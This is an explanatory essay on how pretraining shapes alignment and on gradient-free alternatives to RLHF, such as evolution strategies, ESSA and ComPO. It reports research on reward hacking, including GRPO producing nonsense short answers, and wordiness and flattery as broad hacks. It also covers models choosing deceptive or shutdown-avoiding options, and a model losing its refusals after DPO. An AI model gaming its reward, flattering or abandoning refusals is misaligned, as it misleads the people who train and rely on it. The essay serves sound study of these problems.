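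These counts are higher than the ones for robots, but writing English is a much larger task than moving a few joints, so the number of comparisons alone is weak evidence of how much pretraining saves. How Ziegler and colleagues used GPT-2 is more informative. They asked people to judge only style and relied on the KL penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic, which worked because GPT-2's text was already more or less so. They also started the reward model from GPT-2, since it had to understand language. Pretraining thus supplied the ability to write, part of the objective and most of the reward model.

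A more direct test comes from Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*. The hypothesis in the title holds that a language model learns nearly all its knowledge in pretraining, and that later training mostly brings it to the surface. They make this measurable by asking how short a program can be and still reach a given score on a task when it has access to the model's weights:

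$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\, \mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta \,\}$$

T is the task, δ is the target score, and P_θ is a program P that can use the weights θ. The program may contain a prompt, compressed training examples or a small set of extra weights. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a program of 4,358 bits (about half a kilobyte) brought the pretrained Olmo3-32B to 72.2%. Starting from random weights, the smaller Olmo3-7B scored at most 1.1% with any program tested, but it reached 67.6% after pretraining. On instruction following, the corresponding scores were 26.6% and 68.5%.

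A choice between two replies carries at most one bit, so a few thousand bits is about the scale of a modest RLHF dataset. The comparison is rough, because many different programs might work and Vergara-Browne and colleagues count the length of the finished program, not the work of finding it. They also measure competence, so they avoid the word "aligned". Some programs were much longer, and the pretrained SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, needed one of about 6 gigabytes to reach its best GSM8K score.

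Lambert, in the RLHF Book, thinks the hypothesis is misleading. A few thousand examples can change a model's style and raise some narrow scores, but he points to base models that learn long chains of reasoning through reinforcement learning and then improve on a wide range of tests. In his view, the idea that post-training only draws out what is already there fits light recipes better than the compute-heavy ones used at the frontier. Even so, by his own figures, post-training made up only about 5% of DeepSeek R1's total compute. On either view, both light and heavy post-training start from a model that has already been trained.

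Pretraining also seems to make the search easier. *Neural Thickets* (2026) describes a method that makes many copies of a large model, adds random noise to each copy's weights, keeps the best copies and combines their answers by vote. The method was competitive with PPO, GRPO and evolution strategies. Around small models, improved copies were so rare that finding them took a structured method such as gradient descent. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) repeated the search with 300 noisy copies and kept the best 20. On GSM8K, it found copies that still did better on fresh problems for 12 of 18 models, but on average only a fifth of the selected copies did so.

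Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced the gains but doubt the explanation. They left the weights alone, added a random bias to the model's output scores, and did as well or better on most reasoning tasks. They attribute the gains to varied outputs, selection and voting. If they are right, the result is weaker evidence about the space of weights than it first seemed, and stronger evidence of how much a pretrained model can already do. Either way, most of these tasks have checkable answers, so the result doesn't show that honesty or restraint is as easy to find.

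### Pretraining also supplies values

Human text contains values as well as facts. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso says that pretraining on human data yields something that "understands human values fairly innately now". The article contrasts this with AlphaGo Zero, which mastered Go by playing against itself and had no obvious way to pick up human values. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) is consistent with models getting these values from pretraining. Across a collection of psychology experiments, newer base models matched human behaviour better than older ones, while post-training made models match it less, with a larger effect in newer generations. However, a model can match human behaviour, including human biases, without doing what people want.

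In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on different versions of the training text. They then asked each model questions about topics such as deception and avoiding shutdown, with an aligned and a misaligned option. The model trained on unmodified text chose the misaligned option 45% of the time. Adding synthetic documents about AI systems behaving well, roughly 1% of the training text, cut this to 9%. On questions for which the researchers had generated no documents, the rate fell from 40% to 6%. Removing most discussion of AI helped less, with rates of 31% and 22% on the two sets of questions.

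The difference persisted through later training. After both models received identical supervised fine-tuning and DPO, and with a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the rates were 34% for the ordinary model and 9% for the one trained on the added documents. Answering two-option questions is very different from acting autonomously, and the post-training data mostly concerned misuse, not the risks in the questions. Oddly, a model trained on extra documents about misbehaving AI also ended up better after post-training than the ordinary model. Still, Tice and colleagues give good reason to think that preference tuning adjusts dispositions a model already has.

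Reward models also inherit dispositions from pretraining. Anthropic researchers added a stage of preference pretraining to theirs, using comparisons drawn from sites such as Reddit and StackExchange, and *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) reports that this significantly reduced the amount of feedback required. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes the same three stages of training, first on language, then on public comparisons, then on human feedback. But reward models also inherit value biases from pretraining, according to *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026). Reward models built on Llama and Gemma differed systematically in the values they favoured, even when the researchers controlled the source and quantity of the preference data.

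### What a system without pretraining would need

A system that has never learned from human text needs another source for the concepts that pretraining provides. In a narrow domain, people can supply them by hand. Christiano and colleagues mention earlier work by Riad Akrour and colleagues that used about a hundredth as many comparisons as they did. Its tasks were very small, and its reward was a weighted sum of hand-coded features, so the comparisons only had to set the weights. This approach suits a route planner with a known list of criteria, but it would not suit a system meant to give fair summaries, since nobody can write down the features of fairness.

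The system also needs a safe place to practise and people who keep judging its behaviour as it learns. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start, one Pong agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played endless volleys. Ziegler and colleagues found that early comparisons were enough for style tasks, which required little change from GPT-2. For one of the summary tasks, however, people preferred the model trained with continuing feedback 71% of the time. A learner that starts from random behaviour has to change more, so judgements of its early behaviour will go out of date sooner.

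Using a pretrained language model as the judge is probably the most promising option. The reward need not be differentiable, so the model can score the output of a separate planner or evolved program. The developer has to turn each plan or program into something the model can assess, such as a description of what it would do. The score will not reflect anything the description leaves out, and it will be influenced by the model's own inherited values.

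## Tuning weights from preferences without computing gradients

Since 2024, several research groups have proposed replacing RLHF's reinforcement learning step with zeroth-order methods. These methods can use feedback from automatic checks, reward models, recorded choices or new human judgements.

### One step of evolution strategies

In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned all the weights of billion-parameter language models with a simple form of evolution strategies (ES). Each step starts from the current model, called the parent, whose weights form a list θ.

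1. Perturb: draw N lists of random numbers, ε₁ to ε_N, from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each list has one number per weight. Multiply each list by a small number σ and add it to θ, which gives N modified copies of the model.
2. Score: run every copy on a batch of prompts and record its average reward, R₁ to R_N.
3. Standardize: subtract the mean of these rewards from each one and divide by their standard deviation. Call the results Z₁ to Z_N.
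4. Take the weighted sum: multiply each list of random numbers by its copy's Z, average the products, and move the parent a small distance α times that average.

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \frac{\alpha}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} Z_i\, \varepsilon_i$$

For example, if four copies score 50, 52, 54 and 56, their mean is 53 and their standard deviation is 2.24, so the Z values are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The update adds the random changes of the two better copies and subtracts those of the two worse ones, without using the parent's own score.

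With enough copies, this procedure follows the gradient of a smoothed reward, which is the average reward of the models around θ:

$$J_\sigma(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\big[R(\theta + \sigma\varepsilon)\big], \qquad \nabla J_\sigma(\theta) = \frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\big[R(\theta + \sigma\varepsilon)\,\varepsilon\big]$$

This is the identity from the previous section, applied to random weights instead of random outputs. When the weights are drawn from a normal distribution centred on θ, the derivative of a draw's log-probability with respect to θ is ε/σ. As before, subtracting the mean reward reduces noise. Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards changes only the length of the step.

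Smoothing lets ES use a reward that jumps. Suppose a model has one weight w and earns a reward of 1 if w is above 0, and 0 otherwise. The derivative of this reward is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it doesn't exist. The smoothed reward is the chance that w plus noise lands above 0, which rises smoothly with w and has a slope of about 0.4/σ at the jump. But ES then improves the average reward of weights around the parent's, which may differ from the parent's own reward if σ is large.

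### Results on Countdown and mathematics

Earlier work with this kind of ES had used thousands of copies or more per step. Qiu and colleagues used 30. They compared ES with PPO and GRPO on seven models, using the Countdown arithmetic task. For Qwen2.5-7B, they reported 66.8% accuracy with ES and 52.8% with GRPO. Sarkar and colleagues quote these figures as a baseline for EGGROLL.

Other researchers have found a much smaller difference. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) applied the same ES implementation to two models on Countdown and three sets of math problems. ES came within 3 to 4 percentage points of GRPO but beat it in only one case, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on GSM8K. In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter Llama model reached 37.4% on Countdown with ES and 37.8% with GRPO, with settings tuned for each method.

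A poorly tuned GRPO baseline could explain the original gap. That would weaken the claim that ES reaches higher accuracy, but it would fit another claim from the same lab, that ES is less sensitive to its settings.

Qiu and colleagues published a revised paper at the ICML conference in 2026, with harder mathematics benchmarks, ARC-AGI pattern puzzles and Sudoku. Cognizant's *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2026), a company post about the revision, describes ES as competitive with reinforcement learning on mathematics, not better. *DART-ES* (2026) reports that standard ES raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average on five mathematics benchmarks from 26.54% to 48.34%, while the best model trained by reinforcement learning in the comparison averaged about 49.6%. It is therefore safer to conclude that the two methods perform about equally well than that ES is better.

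These rewards come from checking an answer, not from anyone's preferences. The ES formula works with either kind of reward, but a reward model's scores are less reliable than checking whether an equation holds.

### ESSA

*ESSA* (Korotyshova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) tested gradient-free search with both reward models and automatic checks. The method searches over a few thousand numbers instead of perturbing billions of weights, and an initial round of gradient descent helps choose those numbers.

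This warm start uses LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a cheap form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights. For each chosen weight matrix, LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, and trains only those. Korotyshova and colleagues train them on example answers in the usual supervised way, then split each thin matrix into three parts with a singular value decomposition:

$$A = U \Sigma V^{\top}$$

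U and V contain directions, and Σ contains the singular values, which set how strongly the matrix acts along each direction. ESSA freezes the directions and searches only over the singular values, so it can strengthen or weaken adjustments along existing directions but can't add new ones. If the thin matrices have a width of 8, each has eight singular values. With two thin matrices for each of four attention matrices, that makes 64 values per layer and about 1,800 for all of Qwen2.5-7B.

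The optimizer is CMA-ES, a form of evolution strategies that also learns the shape of the distribution it draws candidates from. If candidates that raise two parameters keep ranking highly, later candidates will tend to raise both. To do this, CMA-ES stores a number for every pair of parameters, which comes to about 1.6 million numbers for 1,800 parameters and would be infeasible for 7 billion parameters. CMA-ES uses only the ranking of the candidates' rewards, so in principle people could rank the candidates directly.

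The GSM8K results below are for Qwen2.5-7B, and the IFEval results are for Llama-3.1-8B. IFEval measures how well a model follows checkable instructions, such as a word limit.

| Method | GSM8K | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised warm start only | 0.723 | 0.451 |
| PPO with LoRA | 0.791 | 0.559 |
| Online DPO with LoRA | 0.818 | 0.559 |
| GRPO with LoRA | 0.823 | 0.483 |
| ESSA | 0.867 | 0.555 |
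| GRPO on all weights, without the warm start | 0.870 | 0.692 |

On GSM8K, ESSA nearly matched GRPO applied to all the weights. On IFEval, it fell well short, but so did every gradient-based method that used LoRA. The shortfall therefore seems more likely to come from using only LoRA than from not using gradients.

When Korotyshova and colleagues used GRPO, a gradient-based method, to train only the small set of singular values that ESSA tunes, its best accuracy on MATH500 was 0.510, compared with 0.723 for ESSA. CMA-ES was not essential, since plain ES scored higher in a separate comparison on GSM8K, although CMA-ES improved faster early on. The warm start's directions helped only slightly. In a short run on GSM8K, ESSA reached 0.838 with them and 0.823 with random directions.

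ESSA's preference experiments come closest to ordinary RLHF. Korotyshova and colleagues tuned Llama-3.1-8B on HelpSteer2, a dataset about helpful replies, and Mistral-7B on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. In each case, an existing reward model scored the replies. They report that ESSA matched or exceeded GRPO with LoRA on both datasets, so the reward model's scores could still guide tuning with a different optimizer. But reward models also scored the test replies, and a high score does not establish that people would prefer those replies.

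ESSA's practical advantages mostly concern hardware. Because it needs no backward pass, it can work directly on a model with heavily compressed weights, and Korotyshova and colleagues fitted a 72-billion-parameter model on one 80-gigabyte GPU. For each candidate, the machines exchange only a 32-bit random seed and a 32-bit reward. On 128 GPUs, a 32-billion-parameter model reached a target accuracy on MATH500 up to 7.8 times faster with ESSA than with GRPO and LoRA.

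### ComPO and the one-bit comparison

DPO needs no reward model, but it has a weakness that a gradient-free method might avoid. Its loss depends on how likely the preferred reply is relative to the rejected one, not on how likely either is on its own. Suppose the preferred reply's probability falls from 10% to 5% and the rejected reply's falls from 8% to 1%. The preferred reply is now five times as likely as the rejected one, up from 1.25 times, so the loss falls, even though 12 percentage points of probability have moved to other replies, which nobody has judged.

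*ComPO* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which this caused harm. A small Gemma model at first refused to explain how a terrorist organization could infiltrate a government agency. After DPO training on pairs of replies, it complied, because probability had moved from the preferred refusals to harmful answers. The problem is worst when the two replies in a pair are very similar, and the paper calls such pairs noisy.

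ComPO perturbs the weights and tests whether each perturbed model makes the preferred reply more likely and the rejected reply less likely. The change in the example above would fail this test because both replies became less likely. For a small perturbation z and an underlying loss with gradient g, the result roughly gives the sign of z·g, which indicates whether the perturbation raises or lowers the loss. ComPO combines many of these yes-or-no results to estimate the gradient's direction, but not its length.

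People choose between the two replies before the model is perturbed. The computer then checks how each perturbation changes the replies' probabilities, so one recorded choice can be used to test any number of perturbations without further human judgment. Like DPO, ComPO needs a system that assigns probabilities to its outputs.

Chen and colleagues prove that the basic version approaches a point where the loss is nearly flat. The number of comparisons it needs depends mainly on how many weights substantially affect the loss, and only logarithmically on the total number of weights. The proof assumes a smooth loss that falls if and only if a model passes the test on every pair.

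Taken literally, that condition is hard to satisfy. Suppose three versions of a model give the preferred and rejected replies these probabilities:

| Version | Preferred reply | Rejected reply |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 10% |
| B | 20% | 30% |
| C | 25% | 25% |

Neither A nor B passes the test against the other, so their losses must be equal, and the same is true of A and C. But C passes against B, so its loss must be lower than B's, which is impossible if both losses equal A's. The theorem is therefore better read as a guide to how the method scales than as a guarantee for a real language model.

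The practical version of ComPO perturbs only the output layer and ignores small entries in the estimated direction. It uses DPO for the clear pairs and the one-bit tests only for the noisy ones. Chen and colleagues report better performance with Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B on three benchmarks of open-ended replies. These results support using ComPO to supplement DPO, but they don't show that it could replace DPO.

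The same group extended the method in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The new version also samples replies, which need no human labels, from the current model. It uses them to estimate the model's KL divergence from the reference model and adjusts its step size based on that estimate. So RLHF's limit on how far a model can move from its reference does not depend on gradients either. In tests on Qwen3 and Gemma-3 models, the new version again improved on existing direct methods, including after adjustment for reply length. Measurements on individual pairs were consistent with preferred replies losing less probability.

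### Learning from people without a reward model

*Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (Zhang and Ying, 2024) uses neither a reward model nor derivatives of the policy. Its algorithm slightly perturbs a policy, runs the original and perturbed versions, and has people compare the results. If 73% prefer the perturbed version's result, the Bradley-Terry formula puts that result's reward 1 point higher. Averaging these differences over many runs estimates how much the perturbation improved the policy. Multiplying that estimate by the perturbation and dividing by the square of the perturbation's size gives a rough estimate of the gradient.

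The approach works with preference formulas other than Bradley-Terry, and in settings where the same action can have different results. DPO's derivation does not cover these settings in general, because it relies on a closed-form link between the reward and the best policy. In Zhang and Ying's simulations of these settings, their algorithms outperformed DPO and PPO.

They also prove that the algorithms approach a policy that no small change would noticeably improve. The remaining error is at most proportional to

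$$\frac{Hd}{T} + \frac{d^2\sqrt{\log M}}{\sqrt{M}} + \frac{Hd\sqrt{d}}{\sqrt{N}}$$

Here d is the number of parameters, H the number of decisions in a run, T the number of updates, N the number of perturbations per update, and M the number of human judgements for each pair of runs. If the policy has ten times as many parameters, keeping the same bound takes ten times as many updates, a thousand times as many perturbations per update, and slightly more than ten thousand times as many judgements of each pair. Real problems may be much easier than this worst-case bound suggests, but the bound offers no practical assurance for a model with billions of weights, where a reward model's ability to reuse human judgements is most valuable.

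### How thirty candidates can be enough

Zhang and Ying's bound makes the success of ES with 30 copies look strange. Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, split the ES update into a part along the gradient and a part at right angles to it. In a simplified model where the reward has a constant slope, the useful part has an average length of α, and the other part a typical length of

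$$\alpha\sqrt{\frac{d-1}{N}}$$

With 7 billion weights and 30 perturbed copies of the model, the part of an evolution strategies (ES) update perpendicular to the gradient is about 15,000 times as long as the part along the gradient. By this measure, ES estimates the gradient very poorly.

#### The Neural Thickets dispute

ES may not need a good estimate because good models are easy to find, as the random search in *Neural Thickets* (March 2026) suggested. Across Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, random changes to the weights improved the score more often in larger models. The changes that helped most with one task tended to hurt performance on others. An untrained network had almost no good solutions near its weights.

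Dufour and colleagues disputed this explanation in October. They compared random weight changes with their random output biases. With OLMo-3-7B-Instruct on MATH-500, the biases raised accuracy from 63.3% to 81.3%, while weight changes raised it to 74.7% with the same number of candidates and votes. With 5,000 candidates for each method, the two were statistically indistinguishable on 22 of 28 combinations of model and task. On Countdown, a majority vote over several answers from the original model did about as well as weight changes. On weaker models, though, choosing candidates by their validation scores still mattered.

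The reply explains the method in *Neural Thickets* better than it explains ES. ES produces a single model and doesn't use voting, so its gains must have another source.

#### Progress from worse candidates

Dailey and colleagues then found that ES can improve a model even when none of the candidate copies beats it. They tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on Countdown and Sudoku, with 30 copies per step and a fixed set of 800 problems. Early on, a fair share of the copies beat their parent. Later, none did for long stretches, yet the parent kept improving.

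These experiments need not contradict *Neural Thickets*, which tested random weight changes on models before this kind of tuning. Dailey and colleagues found that random changes to the base model improved some copies and worsened others, leaving the average reward about the same. By step 100 of ES, the same changes consistently lowered the average.

Smaller changes would have produced some better copies, but training with them made much less progress. Cognizant AI Lab explains that tiny changes produce score differences that are hard to distinguish from noise. Larger changes make the differences clearer, even when they damage every copy. Dailey and colleagues tested 300 random directions at several sizes and found that those that did relatively well at one size usually did so at others.

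With billions of weights, the random perturbations in ES all have almost exactly the same length, so they incur roughly the same penalty for moving away from a good model. The standardizing step subtracts the mean reward, which removes this shared penalty and leaves the differences between directions.

The parent can then improve because the update is much shorter than a perturbation. Dailey and colleagues set σ to 0.001 and α to 0.0005, which makes the typical update about one-eleventh as long. If the penalty grows with the square of the distance, the update incurs about 1/120 of a copy's penalty. Suppose the parent scores 60 and the 30 copies average 53, with a standard deviation of 2.2. If the copies' scores differ from one another only because of the slope of the reward, the update gains about 1.1 points from moving along the gradient and loses about 0.06 to the penalty. The new parent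 scores about 61, even though every copy probably scored below 60.

Noise in real scores also makes the gain smaller. When Dailey and colleagues used only the best of the 30 perturbations, scaled down to the size of a normal update, the model improved but did clearly worse than with the full weighted sum. The same pattern appeared in a 60,000-parameter network trained from random weights on images of handwritten digits, so it does not require pretraining. The pattern was strongest with a large, fixed set of problems.

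The number of weights does not appear in that worked example. The result depends on the total damage that random changes do, and most weights may contribute very little to that total. Zhang and Ying's bound and the sideways-noise ratio both count every weight, so they can make the problem look harder than it is.

#### How little the model has to change

If tuning needs only a simple change, many different sets of weights could produce it. In November, *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* tested how simple the change can be by adding one learned vector to each layer, the same for every input. This raised average accuracy across 18 models and 17 tasks from 62.0% to 74.6%, as much as LoRA did with over a hundred times as many parameters. On this account, a random change to the weights helps if it moves the model into a region where it uses an ability it already has, and a larger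 region is easier to find.

Gradient descent trained those vectors, so the experiment shows that a simple solution exists, but not that random search will find it. *Dominant-Layer ZO* (2026) gives some evidence that it can. It applied ES to a single layer of Qwen3-8B, with only 16 copies per step, and raised accuracy on Countdown from 29.15% to 52.35%, compared with 58.70% when ES adjusted the whole model. The choice of layer mattered a lot, as two others reached only 35.25% and 32.00%.

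Making the same change for every input worked less well when the model had to learn something new. For LoRA adapters trained on an arbitrary letter cipher or lookup table, the part of the change common to all inputs kept 74% of the gain, compared with 92% for adapters trained on simple operations such as copying the input. Preferences about tone or format may resemble the easier cases. A preference that depends on facts or distinctions absent from pretraining could need a more complicated change, and 30 candidates may not be enough for that.

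### Where gradient descent remains

All the language-model experiments above began with a model pretrained by gradient descent, but the methods differ in what else they take from it.

| Method | Further gradient training | Source of the scores or comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| ES on all weights | None required | Automatic checks in these experiments |
| ESSA | Supervised warm start with LoRA | Automatic checks or a gradient-trained reward model |
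| ComPO | Supervised fine-tuning, and DPO on the clear pairs | Recorded human choices |
| Zhang and Ying's policy gradient | None required | New human judgements throughout training |

A method that requires no further gradient training may still start from a model that was trained with gradients. Dailey and colleagues used a version of Qwen that its developer had already tuned to follow instructions, and *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* used a version of Llama tuned the same way by its developer. Those models already had some of the behaviour that RLHF usually provides.

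The reward model is in principle the easiest of these components to replace, since people can score the candidates themselves, but the workload would be enormous. In one of its mathematics experiments, ESSA evaluated 24 candidates on 300 problems at each step, so people would have to read 7,200 replies for each update to the model.

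## Whether a different optimizer learns something different from the same reward

Evolution strategies (ES) and GRPO can bring a language model to about the same score on a task, but two models with the same score may have learned different things. Suppose one model always solves 50 of 100 problems and never the rest, while another solves every problem half the time. Both average 50%. With ten attempts per problem, the first still solves 50 and the second solves nearly all 100. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports this kind of difference, with ES-trained models solving more of the problems than GRPO-trained ones when given several attempts at each.

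That difference favours ES, but alignment depends more on how a model gets its reward and on what happens to behaviour that the reward doesn't measure.

### Averaging over a neighbourhood of models

Qiu and colleagues argue in *Evolution Strategies at Scale* that ES is less prone to reward hacking than reinforcement learning. ES maximizes the average reward over nearby models, so a hack that depends on exact weights adds little to the average because it stops working in most of those models.

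The effect is easy to calculate for a model with one weight. Suppose the reward, plotted against that weight, has a bell-shaped peak of height h and width w, where the width is the standard deviation of the bell. Averaging over normally distributed noise of width σ lowers the top of the peak to

$$h \cdot \frac{w}{\sqrt{w^2 + \sigma^2}}$$

The table applies this formula to five peaks, with noise of width 1.

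| Peak | Height | Width | Height after smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow hack | 3 | 0.1 | 0.30 |
| Intended behaviour, broad | 1 | 3 | 0.95 |
| Broad hack | 1.5 | 3 | 1.42 |
| Intended behaviour, needing precision | 1 | 1 | 0.71 |
| Broad hack with a lower reward | 0.8 | 3 | 0.76 |

The narrow hack scores three times as high as the broad intended behaviour before smoothing, but less than a third as high afterwards. The broad hack in the third row loses only 5% of its height and still scores higher than both kinds of intended behaviour. Smoothing can also reverse a correct ranking. The precise behaviour in the fourth row scores higher than the hack in the fifth before smoothing and lower afterwards.

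ES therefore protects only against hacks that small changes to the weights would break. If a reward model overrates long answers, writing more is probably a broad hack, because many different changes to the weights make a model wordier. Flattery may be similar. Developers using human feedback have the most reason to expect these hacks, because these hacks exploit a general bias in the judgements rather than an unusual output.

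Smoothing also makes a narrow peak wider. Suppose the current weight is 0, the narrow hack is centred at 1 and the broad hill at −3. Without smoothing, the hack's slope at 0 is almost zero, so exact gradient ascent would climb the hill. After smoothing, the hack is ten times as wide and its slope at 0 is 0.18, about the same as the hill's. So ES lowers the peak of a narrow hack but can make the hack easier to detect from a distance.

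Qiu and colleagues also point to a difference in how the methods explore. GRPO samples every token according to the model's probabilities, so a rare trick has many chances to appear and earn a reward. If 1% of answers contain the trick, a group of 30 answers will include it at least once 26% of the time. In their version of ES, each perturbed copy always picks its most likely token, so a trick with a probability of 1% appears only if a change to the weights makes it the most likely choice.

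This second argument does not depend on the shape of the reward, and it may be the better one for language models. But it is an argument for picking the most likely token, a setting that developers could change and that also hides rare good answers.

There is some evidence that ES finds robust models. Qiu and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which Lehman and colleagues compared training a network of nearly 167,000 parameters with ES and training it with an estimate of the ordinary gradient. The network trained with ES was more robust to random changes to its weights. This supports the idea that ES optimizes a neighbourhood of weights, but the experiment did not test reward hacking. Qiu and colleagues say there is still no direct evidence for their explanation that smoothing accounts for how ES and reinforcement learning differ.

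### The conciseness test

In the main experiment behind the claim, Qiu and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct to answer questions more briefly. The reward depended only on how short the answers were, so a short, useless answer could score as well as a short, correct one. They ran each setting four times, for 1,000 steps, and kept the settings whose average reward exceeded 0.85.

| Method | Weight of KL penalty | Average reward | KL divergence from the original model | Reward hacking |
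|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0 | 0.867 ± 0.054 | 0.86 ± 0.61 | In some runs |
| GRPO | 0.01 | 0.871 ± 0.060 | 1.35 ± 0.87 | In some runs |
| GRPO | 0.0167 | 0.911 ± 0.038 | 1.59 ± 0.81 | None seen |
| GRPO | 0.0464 | 0.881 ± 0.062 | 1.38 ± 1.19 | None seen |
| ES, less noise | No penalty | 0.889 ± 0.004 | 0.27 ± 0.10 | None seen |
| ES, more noise | No penalty | 0.919 ± 0.008 | 0.81 ± 0.21 | None seen |

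When GRPO hacked the reward, it produced short answers made of nonsensical symbols. ES never did so, even though its objective had no penalty for moving away from the original model.

The averages leave out the models that hacked. That may explain why GRPO seems to stay closest to the original model when it has no KL penalty, even though the penalty should keep it closer. Qiu and colleagues also say that GRPO's rewards varied 15.5 times as much between runs as ES's, but that ratio compares the most variable GRPO setting with the least variable ES setting. The smallest ratio in the table is just under 5, which is still a clear difference.

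Eight clean ES runs are a small sample. If ES hacked this reward in 30% of runs, all eight would still be clean about 6% of the time. The experiment also tested only one model and one reward, and the hack was crude enough for any reader to notice. It did not use a learned reward model, which would have subtler weaknesses.

A modest KL penalty also stopped the hacking with GRPO. Standard RLHF already includes such a penalty, so it is more useful to compare ES with the two GRPO settings that did not hack. ES had a smaller advantage over these, reaching a slightly higher reward at about half the divergence, and it needed no search for the right penalty.

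Qiu and colleagues draw a much broader conclusion in their impact statement. They expect models fine-tuned with ES to be less likely to lose their ethical guardrails, and they suggest that ES may make it easier to train for ethical behaviour. A test of short answers gives little support for either prediction. The ICML slides for *Evolution Strategies at Scale* list "less tendency to reward hacking" among the method's advantages without qualification.

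### The dispute over forgetting

An optimizer that avoids reward hacking can still damage abilities the reward doesn't measure. Developers usually train a model to refuse harmful requests before anyone tunes it for a particular task. If the later tuning disturbs unrelated behaviour, it may also weaken those refusals.

In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues at UC Berkeley tested whether training with evolution strategies (ES) damages a model's existing abilities. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the Countdown arithmetic task and kept testing it on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage. With ES, the Countdown score levelled off after about 200 steps, but HellaSwag accuracy kept falling, to about 10% below its best value. With GRPO, HellaSwag accuracy stayed level.

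After 500 steps, ES had moved the weights about a thousand times as far as GRPO had. GRPO left about 95% of the weights practically unchanged, while ES altered most of them. Abdi and colleagues concluded that these large, widespread changes caused the forgetting.

Schweighofer, Hayes and colleagues (2026), from Cognizant AI Lab, where Qiu also works, replied in *Overcoming Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning with Evolution Strategies*. They tested more tasks and models and agreed that ES forgets more on average. The median change on tasks outside the training was −2.5 percentage points for ES and +0.3 for GRPO. But training a model on logic puzzles with GRPO also made it considerably worse at school mathematics.

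They also argue that "forgetting" is the wrong word, because the lost performance often returns. In one example, HellaSwag accuracy fell by 8 points over the first 300 steps but recovered fully by the end. Cognizant's *LLM Fine-Tuning Doesn't Have to Mean Forgetting* (2026), a company post about the research, calls this temporary drift rather than permanent damage.

The average result was worse than the example. Over three runs with 30 copies per step, HellaSwag accuracy was still down 8.2 points at the end of training, with a standard deviation of 9.0, so evidently only some runs recovered. A model that drifts back by chance can also drift away again, so one recovery is not a reason to expect another.

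#### A random walk

Both sides' results fit an explanation from *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, by Hoy, Wang and Pan, who work at Miami and Harvard. Most of an ES update is random, and the task corrects only the part of it that affects the task. In other directions the random steps accumulate. If chance alone moves the weights, Schweighofer and colleagues give the expected squared distance from the starting point under this account as

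$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\theta_T - \theta_0\|^2 = \frac{\alpha^2\, T\, d}{N}$$

Here θ₀ and θ_T are the weights before training and after T steps, α is the step size, d is the number of weights and N is the number of perturbed copies. With the settings Qiu and colleagues used for Countdown (a step size of 0.0005 and 30 copies), 500 steps would move a typical weight by about 0.002, twice the size of the random changes ES makes to produce each copy. With 256 copies, it would move by 0.0007.

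GRPO doesn't drift like this, because a group of answers that all earn the same reward produces no update to the weights. ES keeps changing the weights because its 30 perturbed copies of the model rarely score exactly alike, and standardizing the scores gives even trivial differences the same spread as large ones. This makes long ES runs risky. After the Countdown score levelled off, further training brought little benefit and more drift, and Hoy and colleagues suggest stopping early.

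#### Anchored ES

Schweighofer and colleagues instead add a pull towards the original weights, which they call anchored weight decay. After each ordinary ES update, the method makes a second, smaller change:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha\lambda\,(\theta - \theta_0)$$

The number λ sets how strongly the weights are pulled back toward their original values. With λ = 10 and a step size of 0.0005, the pull removes half a percent of the distance at each step. Random drift levels off at roughly the amount plain ES would accumulate in 100 steps, however long training lasts. The method needs no extra runs of the model and adds 1–2% to the training time.

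The table gives the changes in accuracy, in percentage points, after Schweighofer and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on Countdown.

| Version of ES | Countdown | Average of six other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 30 copies | +45.3 | −5.2 |
| 128 copies | +48.6 | −0.6 |
| 256 copies | +48.4 | +0.3 |
| 30 copies with an anchor | +43.8 | −1.0 |

More copies reduce the forgetting, as the formula predicts, but require more computation. The anchor reduces it by about as much but lowers the Countdown score by 1.5 points. An anchor that is too strong stops the model from learning the task.

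The anchor serves the same purpose as RLHF's KL penalty, but it limits change in the weights rather than in the outputs. In these experiments, GRPO had a KL penalty and plain ES had neither limit. Part of the apparent difference between the two optimizers may therefore be due to the KL penalty.

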